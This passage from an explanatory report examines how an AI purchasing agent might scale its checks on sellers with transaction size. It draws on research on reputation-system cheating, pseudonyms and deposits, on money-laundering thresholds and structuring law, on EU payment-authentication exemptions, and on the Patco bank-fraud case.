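Often the agent can't check as many deals as it would like, because its manager may have time for only two calls a day. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) analyse how a principal should divide a resource among people who all want as much as possible when the principal can audit only some of them. In the best scheme, requests below a cutoff go through without an audit, while those above it enter a pool for random audits. The scheme also adjusts how much people receive, to keep them honest. A purchasing agent could use a similar pool to decide which deals to call its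 manager about, but a seller who could use ten names might avoid the pool by splitting one large request into ten small ones.

### Good ratings from small sales

An agent that relies on a seller's ratings to save time can be misled by a patient cheat, who delivers sixty cables just as an honest seller would. Sixty good reviews for cables may therefore be no evidence about a $12,000 laptop order.

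*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested how well reputation systems cope with such sellers in a simulated market of 100 buyers and 750 sellers over 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a deliberate cheating strategy. Buyers paid first and learned only 14 days later whether the seller had cheated. Buyers always reported their experiences truthfully, which gave the reputation systems better information than they would get in a real market.

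One strategy was to deliver on small sales and cheat on large ones, while keeping a healthy ratio of honest to dishonest sales. Another was to cheat from the start and open a new account once the old one had a bad reputation. The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's in the second half of the simulation, so cheating was more profitable than honesty wherever the figure is above 100%.

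| Reputation system | Random cheating | Honest on small sales, cheating on large | Cheating under new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen (buyers learn from their own purchases) | 122% | 146% | 5,573% |
| Beta (buyers pool their reports) | 63% | 126% | 229% |
| TRAVOS (own experience first, then reports) | 58% | 225% | 310% |
| Yu and Singh (own experience first, then neighbours) | 82% | 200% | 263% |
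| Basic Trunits (sellers put trust units at risk) | 0% | 35% | 292% |

Most of the systems made honesty more profitable than cheating when cheats acted at random, which is how designers usually test them. Four of the five failed against sellers who were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. The exception, Basic Trunits, is Kerr and Cohen's own design. Each sale requires the seller to have trust units in proportion to its value, and the market operator holds them in escrow until the buyer reports back. An honest sale increases the seller's balance and cheating forfeits the units, so a seller can't qualify for a laptop order through a run of cable sales. But the operator gave every new account some units, and cheats used these up and then opened another account.

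Kerr and Cohen did not try to optimise the cheats' settings. They also showed that a cheat doesn't need to know which system a market uses, because it can run several strategies at once through separate accounts and leave the unsuccessful ones idle. Their figures come from one simulated market with an unusually large share of cheats, so they show that the strategies can work but don't indicate how much fraud to expect elsewhere. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a cheat can exploit four trust models indefinitely by alternating between cooperation and cheating in a cycle, although a fifth model resists any single fixed cycle.

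An agent can protect itself by checking whether the seller has delivered orders of similar size to buyers who don't appear to be the seller's own accounts.

### What a new name costs

The inspection formula depends on F, which is what the seller has to lose. That may be almost nothing if the seller can drop its name for free. If F is zero, the agent must check every transaction, whatever the stake, and even that is not enough unless the checks catch every cheat.

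Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how free names affect a community. Members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In every period, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

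If players can't change names, punishing only those who cheated in the previous period is enough to keep almost everyone cooperating. If they can, a player can cheat and then pass for a newcomer under a new name. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then a single typing mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept this to earn a good reputation. A player who cheats and returns under a new name has to start again as a newcomer, which removes the gain from cheating. If a share x of the players leaves in each period, this treatment of newcomers reduces the gains from full cooperation by a fraction x/(2 − x), or about 5% when a tenth leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make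 mistakes, no other equilibrium does substantially better.

Honest newcomers bear this burden too. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, for example, a trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope for one in return. A purchasing agent could similarly demand a discount from a new seller or start with small orders. Friedman and Resnick's result favours the discount, because it passes value to the buyer, whereas small orders give up trades that would have benefited both sides. The discount deters cheating only if it costs a new seller at least as much as the seller could gain by cheating and starting again, and few honest newcomers could afford such a discount on a $12,000 order.

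Entry fees are a more explicit form of dues. They let everyone trust newcomers immediately, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat can keep out an honest seller who is poor or plans to sell only a few things. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one identifier per market, so nobody can come back under a second one. The person can stay anonymous because the intermediary can sign the identifier without seeing it. This restores nearly full cooperation in their model. A real intermediary would also have to deal with someone who registers ten companies, each of which might count as a new person.

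### When a better reputation raises the temptation

A seller with an established name has more to lose by cheating than a newcomer does, but it can also steal more because it attracts larger orders. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice between cheating and dealing honestly for AI agents that sell services under names they can replace.

The seller's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much recent evidence supports them). Together they determine V, the value of the business customers entrust to the seller each period. Five stars from two customers attract less business than five stars from two thousand, and a long record of bad ratings attracts none.

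In each period the seller either delivers or cheats. If it delivers, it earns a share h of V, less the cost of good work, and its reputation moves gradually towards its latest ratings. If it cheats, it takes a larger share g of V, then pays a cost r to restart with a poor reputation. The seller compares the immediate gain from cheating with the future earnings it would give up, discounting those earnings by a factor of w per period.

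When reputation changes very slowly, a steady honest business is worth hV/(1 − w), while cheating brings in gV immediately. If g is greater than h/(1 − w), each extra dollar of business adds more to the gain from cheating than to the value of staying honest, so the temptation to cheat grows with the seller's reputation. If g is smaller, a better reputation makes the seller safer to deal with.

In their numerical examples, Gatta and colleagues let a seller who cheats take 70% of V, the business its reputation brings in each period, while an honest seller earns 6%. When w, the seller's patience, is 0.9, honest business is worth 60% of V over time, which is less than the 70% from cheating. If V is 1 for the best possible reputation and restarting costs 0.05, as they assume, their formula implies that the seller stays honest while V is below about 0.45 and cheats above that. If restarting is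 free, the seller cheats at every level of V. With a more patient seller (w = 0.95), honest business is worth 120% of V, so a better reputation gives the seller more reason to stay honest.

A buyer that sees only the ratings would trust the impatient seller most when cheating had become worthwhile. The buyer needs to know how much business the seller currently has, how quickly it could rebuild under a new name, and whether it expects to stay in the market.

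Gatta and colleagues then add a deposit, which blockchain developers call a stake, that the seller forfeits if it cheats. The deposit is set as a share of V. It reduces the gain from cheating, but it also ties up money that an honest seller could have used elsewhere. If this costs 3% of the deposit per period, then with the numbers above, a deposit of about 8% of V is enough to keep the impatient seller honest at every level of reputation. This is far less than the 70% it could steal, because the prospect of losing future business and bearing the restart cost also deters cheating.

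Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit lowers the quality of an honest seller's work, because the cost of the deposit makes extra business less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. Cheating is also generally attractive in more situations when a seller can keep trading under the same name after a fraud, with only a slightly lower rating, than when it has to start again.

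The model is theoretical and uses no market data. It assumes that reputation changes smoothly and predictably, and it leaves out fake reviews, which are common enough on some agent markets to need separate treatment. The simple comparison also becomes less accurate when ratings react quickly to recent behaviour. The model still explains why a good record can't replace a limit on exposure.

### Deposits and escrow in place of checks

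A larger deposit can make up for a weaker check. If the agent checks every time, the inspection formula implies that the seller must stand to lose at least S(1 − d)/d to be deterred from fraud on the laptop order. That amount is $12,000 if the check catches half of all cheats, $1,333 if it catches 90%, and about $121 if it catches 99%.

If the seller's deposit covers the whole $12,000 and goes to the buyer when the laptops don't arrive, the agent hardly needs to investigate the seller. At an interest rate of 5% a year, tying up $12,000 for two weeks costs the seller about $23. The deposit therefore costs less than a $30 credit report, and it protects the buyer better. The seller will probably add the cost to its price, and an honest small shop may not have $12,000 to spare.

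Escrow ties up the buyer's money instead, which suits a new seller with little capital, though they have to finance the laptops until the payment arrives. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard that developers proposed in February 2026 for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain with an evaluator.

Both arrangements need somebody to decide whether the seller has kept its promise. Friedman and Resnick point out that a bond requires a central authority, which many people on the internet distrust, and that escrow services have significant transaction costs. The seller also risks dealing with a buyer who receives the laptops and denies it.

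These arrangements work best when delivery is easy to judge. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that an agent delegating a task can rely on automatic checks, without trusting whoever does the work, if the result is easy to verify, but needs a highly trusted partner or expensive oversight if it is hard to verify. Anyone can count twenty laptops, but to find out whether a price quote was five minutes old, the evaluator would have to buy the same quote elsewhere, which costs as much as the original. For the data seller, the agent is therefore better off with random tests and a low limit on prepayment.

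## What do money-laundering thresholds show?

For more than fifty years, laws against money laundering have required banks to base some of their checks on the amount of money involved. Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through the financial system so that they look legitimate. The laws make banks and certain other businesses identify their customers and report some of their activity. Most customers are honest and thorough checks are expensive, so these businesses have much the same problem as a purchasing agent, and their experience shows what happens when a fixed amount triggers a check.

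### Who gets checked, and how closely

The basic check is called customer due diligence. The business identifies the customer and confirms the identity from documents or another reliable source. If the customer is a company, the business finds out who ultimately owns or controls that company. The business also asks what the account is for and monitors whether transactions fit that purpose.

How thoroughly a firm checks a customer depends on the risk, which regulators call the risk-based approach. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, has drafted a standard that requires firms to adjust their checks to the risk of each customer, relationship or one-off transaction. A low-risk customer may get simplified due diligence, such as less frequent updates to the bank's records. For enhanced due diligence, which applies to high-risk customers, the bank typically asks where the money came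 from, gets a senior manager's approval and monitors the account more closely.

The amount of money involved can also trigger the enhanced level of checks. European Union (2024) rules require extra checks on some higher-risk relationships in which a firm handles at least €5 million for a very wealthy customer. More often, the enhanced level applies because the customer is, for example, a senior politician or a bank in a high-risk country.

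Most countries base their anti-money-laundering rules on recommendations that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, adopted in 2012 and last amended in June 2026. A February 2025 amendment requires countries to allow and encourage simplified measures where the risk is lower. Before that, a cautious bank could treat these measures as permitted but not encouraged.

Several triggers for customer checks apply whatever the amount. Under Article 19 of the EU's new regulation, for example, a business must check a customer when it starts a lasting relationship, even if the first deposit is €5. Nobody yet knows how much money will pass through the account, so the first transaction is a poor guide to the exposure.

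Suspicion of money laundering also triggers checks, as does doubt about identity documents the business already holds. The EU regulation requires checks too when there is doubt about whether the person dealing with the business is authorised to act for the customer, and a customer's AI agent could easily raise that doubt. A purchasing agent has less reason to check a seller it suspects when the deal is small. If the seller charges $0.007 per data request, the agent can buy elsewhere without finding out whether its suspicion was right.

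### The current amounts

Thresholds matter most for customers without a lasting relationship, such as someone who uses an exchange office once. The FATF recommendations call for due diligence on such customers' occasional transactions above $15,000 or €15,000. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), most of which applies from 10 July 2027, sets a lower threshold of €10,000.

The best-known American threshold requires a bank, casino or similar business to report any customer who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined this rule in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The Treasury chose the figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023.

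| Rule | Amount | What the business must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF, occasional transactions | Above $15,000 or €15,000 | Customer due diligence | Current standard |
| FATF, cross-border transfers between individuals | Above $1,000 or €1,000 | Send standard details with the payment | Revised in 2025, due by the end of 2030 |
| EU, occasional transactions | €10,000 or more | Customer due diligence | From July 2027 |
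| EU, occasional transfers of funds | €1,000 or more | Customer due diligence | From July 2027 |
| US, cash | Above $10,000 in a day | Report the transaction and the people involved | In force |
| US, suspicious activity | Usually $5,000 or more, $2,000 for some businesses | Report the suspicion | In force |
| US, transfers | $3,000 or more | Keep records and pass on identifying details | In force |

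The transfer rule changed most in 2025. FATF (2025) now asks for a name, address and date of birth for cross-border payments between individuals. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates travel rule* gives the end of 2030 as the deadline. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a year of birth is enough if the full date isn't available, and that the minimum information for domestic transfers and transfers below the threshold stays the same. The revision also requires financial institutions to use tools against fraud and mistaken payments, so the rule, which targets criminals' money, now partly protects payers too.

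In the United States, most of the pressure is for fewer reports. U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House committee sent the bill to the full House in March. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would set the same threshold. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau in charge of these rules, proposed a wider reform in April 2026 that did not change the thresholds. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML* (2026) reports that FinCEN's director has since said the Treasury may raise them.

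EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reported in November that FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had dropped a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers to $250. According to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, the six-year-old proposal would also have covered cryptocurrency.

Two other American ideas concern what a business already knows about its customer. Banks once had to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account. FinCEN has lifted that duty, and Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) describes a November proposal to make the change part of the rules. The change makes sense under the value-of-information rule, because a second look at the same documents rarely changes a decision. The Treasury is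 also considering thresholds that take account of how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Such thresholds are riskier, because a patient criminal can build a clean record, as dishonest sellers do with small sales.

The EU may vary its thresholds by sector. AMLA's *Consultation Paper on Criteria and Thresholds* (2026) covers which high-risk businesses, sectors or transactions should have lower thresholds. Varied thresholds fit the check rule better than a single threshold for everyone.

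### Splitting as a crime

People can avoid a threshold by splitting a transaction into smaller ones, so the rules add related transactions together. The draft EU standard defines linked transactions as those with the same or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant features in common, over a specific period. AMLA says one reason for linking them is to prevent evasion. The American cash rule uses a narrower window of one business day. Since 1987, a bank has had to add up all cash transactions that it knows to be by or for the same person on that day, including those at different branches and cash machines.

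To add up three $4,000 deposits, a bank must have recorded who made each one, even though each is well below the threshold. GAO found that some banks take details from everyone who hands over cash, some start at amounts as low as $500, and three large banks collect nothing below $10,000. So a threshold on totals still requires a simple identity check on small transactions. This is easier for a purchasing agent, because it already has an invoice and a payment address for every purchase.

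Aggregation also leaves gaps. Someone who deposits $9,000 a day for ten days moves $90,000 without triggering a cash report, and so does someone who deposits $9,000 at each of ten banks on the same day. US law addresses these gaps by making it a federal crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. Congress created the offence in 1986, after courts disagreed on whether people who kept every transaction under the threshold had broken any law.

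Waldemar Ratzlaf was convicted of this offence after trying to pay a gambling debt in cash. He owed a Reno casino $160,000 and brought $100,000. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each one. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew splitting the money was illegal. Congress changed the law that year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that a person knew of the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

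The offence of structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid a reporting threshold, is useful because the intention to hide is often better evidence than the amount. GAO reports that financial institutions flagged more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year between 2019 and 2023. Many law enforcement officials told GAO that the cash-reporting rule pushes criminals to split transactions, which makes them easier to catch. But many bank representatives said that honest customers who dislike giving personal information also sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it up, which may be a crime and obliges the bank to report them.

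A purchasing agent can't count on this kind of deterrence. A laptop seller who sends sixty small invoices to stay under a firm's private threshold doesn't commit the structuring offence, although taking the money without sending the laptops is still fraud. The agent should treat split invoices as a reason to check further rather than as proof of fraud, since the seller may simply bill by the box.

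### Who reads twenty million reports?

American businesses filed 20.9 million cash reports in fiscal year 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002. GAO examined access records for the 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023 and found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's main search portal. The share was low partly because the newest reports had been available for only a few months, but it was still just 7.6% for reports filed in 2014.

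The access records miss some use of the reports, because an investigator can read a summary on the search screen without opening the report, and some agencies keep copies on their own systems. The records can also overstate use, because downloading a batch of 5,000 reports counts as opening all of them. GAO therefore added 2023 records from several agencies' internal systems and found that agencies had opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports that year.

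GAO also surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, and 197 replied. From the replies, it estimated that 96% of agencies had used cash reports in the previous three years and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. These estimates are consistent with the low access figures because investigators mostly search by a suspect's name and can't know in advance which reports they will need. But an estimated 64% of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently with reports of suspicious activity instead.

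The cost of a report is disputed. GAO calculated an average of about $3.40 from FinCEN's figures, while some banks and credit unions gave estimates between $10 and $81. At $3.40 each, the 2023 reports would have cost about $71 million, or roughly $63 for each report that an agency eventually opens in the portal. At $81 each, they would have cost $1.7 billion, or $1,500 for each one opened.

Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have cut the number of filings in 2023 by 65%. But more than half of the reports that agencies opened were for $20,000 or less, because there are so many reports of that size. Agencies opened 3.4% of reports above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below, so the amount is a weak guide to which reports they want. The type of business is a better guide. Agencies opened 9.8% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, compared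 with 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions.

Adjusting the $10,000 reporting threshold for inflation would have removed at least 90% of the filings each year since 2014. If a report costs as much in real terms as it did in 1972, the amount at which it is worth filing should have risen with prices. But software now does part of the work, which is a reason for a smaller increase. Most law enforcement agencies want to keep the current threshold, and an estimated 76% think a higher one would hurt their work, though they don't pay for the filings. Dollar tiers in an AI agent's software can go out of date in the same way, so a firm that uses them should recalculate them whenever prices, check costs or fraud rates change.

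Banks are allowed to stop filing reports on certain safe customers, such as companies listed on a major stock exchange. Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely use these exemptions, because establishing and documenting one takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. A lighter tier of checks saves effort only if deciding who belongs in it takes less work than running the full check.

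### Cost against criminal money

In a June letter to FinCEN, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) put the US financial sector's yearly compliance cost at $59 billion. Cash reports account for less than 3% of this, even if each costs $81. The committee's leaders also counted about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025 and cited an older industry estimate that 4% of these reports lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement.

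Ronald Pol's *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020) made the harshest comparison of costs and results. Pol estimated that the worldwide anti-money-laundering system has an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. In round numbers, authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, and businesses spend about $300 billion on compliance.

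All three figures are very uncertain. Criminals hide the money they launder, and the cost estimates extrapolate from surveys of compliance staff. The $59 billion comes from a study for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. A larger problem is that the comparison counts only money that the authorities recover. A rule that deterred every launderer from using banks would recover nothing and look like a complete waste, just as random checks seem pointless once they have deterred every cheat.

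The evidence that the rules deter much crime is also weak, and this objection doesn't show that they do. GAO estimated that only 13% of agencies track their use of cash reports. Of the 23 agencies that explained how, two measured outcomes. Criminal investigators at the US tax service traced about 35 cases a year to cash reports. The total benefit is therefore unknown, and Pol's ratio is better evidence that little criminal money is recovered than that the rules aren't worth having.

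### Customers who cost too much to check

Suppose a bank earns $100 a year from a corner shop that handles a lot of cash, and enhanced due diligence on the shop costs $400 a year. The law requires the check, so the bank loses money on the account even if it is certain the owner is honest. The cheapest solution is to close the account, which regulators call de-risking.

In a 2018 survey of banks along the US border with Mexico, GAO estimated that about 80% had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering, because such customers attracted closer scrutiny from supervisors. The survey couldn't show how many of those customers were honest. Some people also avoid banks by choice, and privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having an account in a 2021 survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US deposit insurer, cited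 in GAO's report on cash reports.

A firm can create the same problem for its suppliers. If it requires a $30 credit report on every new seller, and an honest deal earns it a tenth of the price, any single order below $300 from a new seller loses money. An agent that follows the rule will place those orders only with established sellers. It would do better to buy small items unchecked, with a cap on exposure, an option banks don't have for new accounts.

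### Why a buying agent needs other thresholds

A bank that accepts $12,000 of drug money loses nothing on the deposit and may even earn a fee, while the harm falls on other people. Without the law, the bank's own loss in the check rule would be close to zero, so it would hardly ever check. Supervisors change this by threatening fines, which gives the bank reason to do whatever keeps the supervisors satisfied. House Financial Services Committee leaders complain that banks file reports defensively for this reason.

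The purchasing agent has good reason to start some checks far below the $10,000 reporting threshold, because its principal bears the loss from a bad purchase directly. If a laptop seller takes $200 and disappears, the principal loses $200, whereas an investigator would learn almost nothing from a $200 cash deposit. The agent can also skip checks that a bank has to make. If a supermarket deposits $15,000 in cash every evening, its bank must report each deposit unless it has exempted the supermarket, but an agent that pays a trusted supplier $15,000 a week would learn little from vetting the supplier again.

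A bank can accept a cash deposit and still report it, so a false alarm costs a few dollars of paperwork. A purchasing agent that wrongly flags a seller can lose the deal. The $10,000 threshold is therefore no guide to when an agent should refuse a transaction.

Knowing that a seller has passed a bank's checks is still useful to a buyer. It suggests that a real person is behind the account, which makes it harder for the seller to start again under a new name. But it doesn't show that the seller is honest, because many real people cheat.

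### When the rules bind an agent's operator

Money-laundering rules apply to certain types of business. The reform that FinCEN proposed in April covers banks, casinos, insurers, money services businesses and operators of credit card systems, among others. A firm doesn't become one of these businesses by letting software spend the firm's own money. The buyer's and seller's banks must each carry out due diligence on their own customer, but these rules don't require an ordinary buyer to vet the seller.

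However, US rules may treat a company as a money transmitter if it runs agents for other people, takes in their funds and passes them on to sellers. Money transmitters have to register, run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious activity. The rules exempt companies that move money only as a necessary part of selling goods or providing some other service, so whether a company is covered depends on the details of its business. An operator whose software only sends instructions to the customer's own bank probably falls outside the definition.

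Payments in digital tokens may pass through fewer checks. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that US agencies proposed in June that companies issuing dollar tokens should have to check only the customers they serve directly. The agencies provisionally rejected requiring checks on everyone who holds the tokens, which they consider unfeasible. Under this proposal, the issuer would have no duty to identify a data seller who receives tokens in a private wallet and never deals with the issuer, so the agent can't assume that anyone else has identified the seller.

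US sanctions rules are separate from money-laundering rules and have no general minimum amount. They forbid American firms to deal with people and companies on the government's sanctions lists without a licence. A purchasing agent that pays a listed seller $0.007 can therefore put its principal in breach, even if the seller delivers exactly the data the principal wanted.

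## How do payment systems set checks by amount, and who bears the loss?

A bank usually loses nothing when it fails to detect a money launderer, but when it pays a thief, someone loses the money. Payment rules therefore set both how carefully a bank must check a payment order and who bears the loss if the check fails. A purchasing agent should do more checking of its own when its principal would bear more of that loss.

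Most of the bank's checks verify that the order comes from its customer, but the agent also needs to know whether the seller is honest.

### Small payments without a password

In the European Union, the basic check on an online payment is strong customer authentication, detailed in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). The payer gives at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). This check produces a code that works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't send the money elsewhere.

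The regulation lets payment providers, such as banks and card issuers, skip this check on online payments of up to €30 if the payer's earlier online payments since the last authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. A thief with stolen card details can therefore take at most €130 under the first limit and €180 under the second before the provider has to authenticate the payer. Splitting the theft between shops doesn't help, because the limits cover the payer's online payments across all shops. Contactless payments in shops have a similar exemption, with limits of €50 for each payment and €150 or five payments in total.

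An agent that paid for data by card at €0.007 a request could make more than 14,000 requests between authentications under the first counter, but only six under the second.

### A limit that depends on measured fraud

For larger online payments, a provider can skip authentication only if its own fraud rate is low enough. The lower the rate, the larger the payments it can exempt. The last column of the table shows the highest permitted card fraud rate multiplied by the largest exempt payment.

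| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, transfers | Expected fraud on the largest card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |

The provider must also screen each payment as it happens, and can't use the exemption if it finds, for example, malware, unusual spending or a payee in a high-risk location. It calculates its fraud rate over 90 days by dividing the value of fraudulent online payments by the value of all online payments of that type. Money it later recovers still counts as fraud. If the rate goes over the limit, the provider must tell its regulator immediately, and after two consecutive quarters over the limit it must stop using that band. It can start again after one quarter within the limit. Auditors review the figures at least once a year.

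A fixed threshold depends on the amount at stake but not on the probability of fraud. The European bands use both, as the check rule does, and keep the expected fraud on the largest exempt card payment at 15 cents or less. If thieves adapt by keeping payments below €250, the provider's fraud rate rises and it may lose the exemption for that band. A provider that gets better at detecting fraud can qualify to skip checks on larger payments.

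The method has weaknesses. The limit applies to all of a provider's online payments of one type, so a provider can stay within it despite a high fraud rate on exempt payments if the rate on the rest is low enough. The response can also take six months.

A firm could set its purchasing agent's limits similarly, raising the amount the agent may spend without a check as long as losses stay low. But a firm that makes 50 purchases a quarter from sellers with a 1% fraud rate will see any fraud in only about two quarters out of five, so it would need figures from many firms, perhaps collected by the company that supplies the agent.

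### Fraud with and without authentication

Payment providers reported €4.2 billion of fraud in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication as with it. When the seller's provider was outside the area, where authentication may not be mandatory, the rate without it was three times as high by value.

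For bank transfers, unlike cards, authenticated payments had the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of transfer that providers exempt from authentication, such as payments between a customer's own accounts, which few thieves target. Providers also choose which card payments to exempt, so neither comparison measures how much fraud authentication prevents.

Among online card payments in the second half of 2024, fraud made up 0.11% of the value exempted as low-value and 0.08% of the value exempted because the provider's analysis found little risk. For payments to recipients the customer had listed as trusted, the rate was 0.02%. The rate for all card payments in 2024 was 0.033%. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting the common exemptions. That is plausible, but the overall rate includes payments in shops, where fraud is rarer, which probably explains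 part of the gap.

Even at a fraud rate of 0.11%, the average loss on a €30 payment is about three cents, roughly what two seconds of an employee's time costs at the $60 an hour assumed earlier. Skipping the check on small payments can therefore make sense, even though their fraud rate is more than three times the average. The provider is liable if a payment it exempted turns out to be unauthorised, so it has a reason to choose exemptions carefully.

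Authentication does little when a fraudster persuades the real customer to pay. These cases made up more than half the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, and Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) says they are increasing and will need new countermeasures. A fake laptop shop that asks for a bank transfer is an example, since the payer intends to pay it.

### A check for every transfer

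Verification of payee, which compares a payee's name with the account number, has no minimum amount. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer it on euro transfers, whether for €5 or €50,000. This is reasonable under the check rule, because the smallest stake worth checking falls towards zero as the cost of a check does. False alarms also do little harm, because a mismatch doesn't block the payment. With no minimum, a cheat can't avoid the check by splitting a payment into smaller ones.

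Speed is another reason to automate the check. According to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*, euro-area banks now have to settle instant transfers of any amount within ten seconds, which leaves them seconds instead of hours to detect fraud.

An agent still needs a rule for what to do after a mismatch. For the $12,000 laptop order, it could spend $10 on a call to the seller's firm, using a phone number that didn't come from the invoice. For a $40 cable, it could buy elsewhere. The worst rule would be to pay automatically, since the bank isn't liable after a warning.

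### How a $1 threshold helped thieves

Unlike name checks, security questions become less secure when they are asked repeatedly, because each time gives a thief another chance to learn the answers. This was the problem in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), decided by the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court.

Patco, a small construction company in Maine, used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll. It paid on Fridays, always from computers in its own offices, and its largest payroll payment was $36,634.74. Its bank, Ocean Bank, had software that gave every transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. If the score was above 750 or the transaction was above a set amount, the bank asked security questions that the customer had answered in advance.

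The bank set that amount at $100,000 in 2007. In June 2008 it lowered the amount to $1, which it defended in court as a way to target low-value fraud. From then on, Patco's staff had to type the same answers for every payment. Keyloggers, programs that secretly record typing, were already well known in banking. The company behind the risk-scoring software had warned against frequent use of such questions as early as 2005.

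In May 2009, thieves logged in with a Patco employee's password and the correct answers to security questions. Over several days they ordered six payments totaling $588,851.26 to people Patco had never paid before. The first, for $56,594, received a risk score of 790, while Patco's normal scores ranged from 10 to 214. Nobody at the bank looked at the score or called Patco. The company found out six days later, when one of its owners opened a letter about payments that had bounced because of invalid account numbers. The bank blocked or recovered part of the money, which left Patco with a loss of $345,444.43.

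The First Circuit held that Ocean Bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. Asking security questions on every payment had made the answers easier to steal, and a high risk score no longer triggered any extra checks. The court stressed that no single failure decided the case. Other banks reviewed suspicious payments by hand or gave customers devices that generated one-time passwords, and Ocean Bank did neither. The parties still disputed whether a keylogger had stolen the answers, partly because a scan of Patco's computers had deleted the evidence.

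The old threshold alone wouldn't have been enough either. The first payment's score would still have triggered the questions, and the thieves might not have known the answers. But the payments of 11 and 12 May, for $99,068 and $91,959, were under $100,000 and scored below 750, so the bank would have let them through without questions. A phone call after the first alarm would probably have prevented most of the loss.

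The appeals court sent the case back without deciding who had to pay. The bank then agreed to pay about $390,000, which the law firm Mintz (2012) describes as the unrecovered money plus interest.

An agent that asks its principal to approve every cable purchase may cause a similar problem. A manager who gets fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them, even one for $12,000.

### The law on how much care is enough

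The *Patco* decision applied Maine's version of section 4A-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have enacted. Under this section, which covers electronic transfers by businesses, a bank normally bears the loss if it pays an order that its customer never authorised. The bank can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can shift the loss back by proving that the thief did not get in through its staff or a source it controlled.

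To decide whether a bank's security procedure is reasonable, a court considers the customer's wishes, the alternatives the bank offered and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. It also considers what the bank knows about the customer, including the "size, type and frequency" of its usual payment orders. The procedure doesn't have to be the best available. A $12,000 payment may be routine for one firm and alarming for another, so a single threshold for all customers is hard to defend.

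A customer can also waive this protection. If it turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by orders that pass a weaker one, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable. A firm that gives up call-backs so its agent can pay faster may be taking on the risk of theft.

Negligence law has a more general test, the Hand formula. Judge Learned Hand stated it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

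B < PL.

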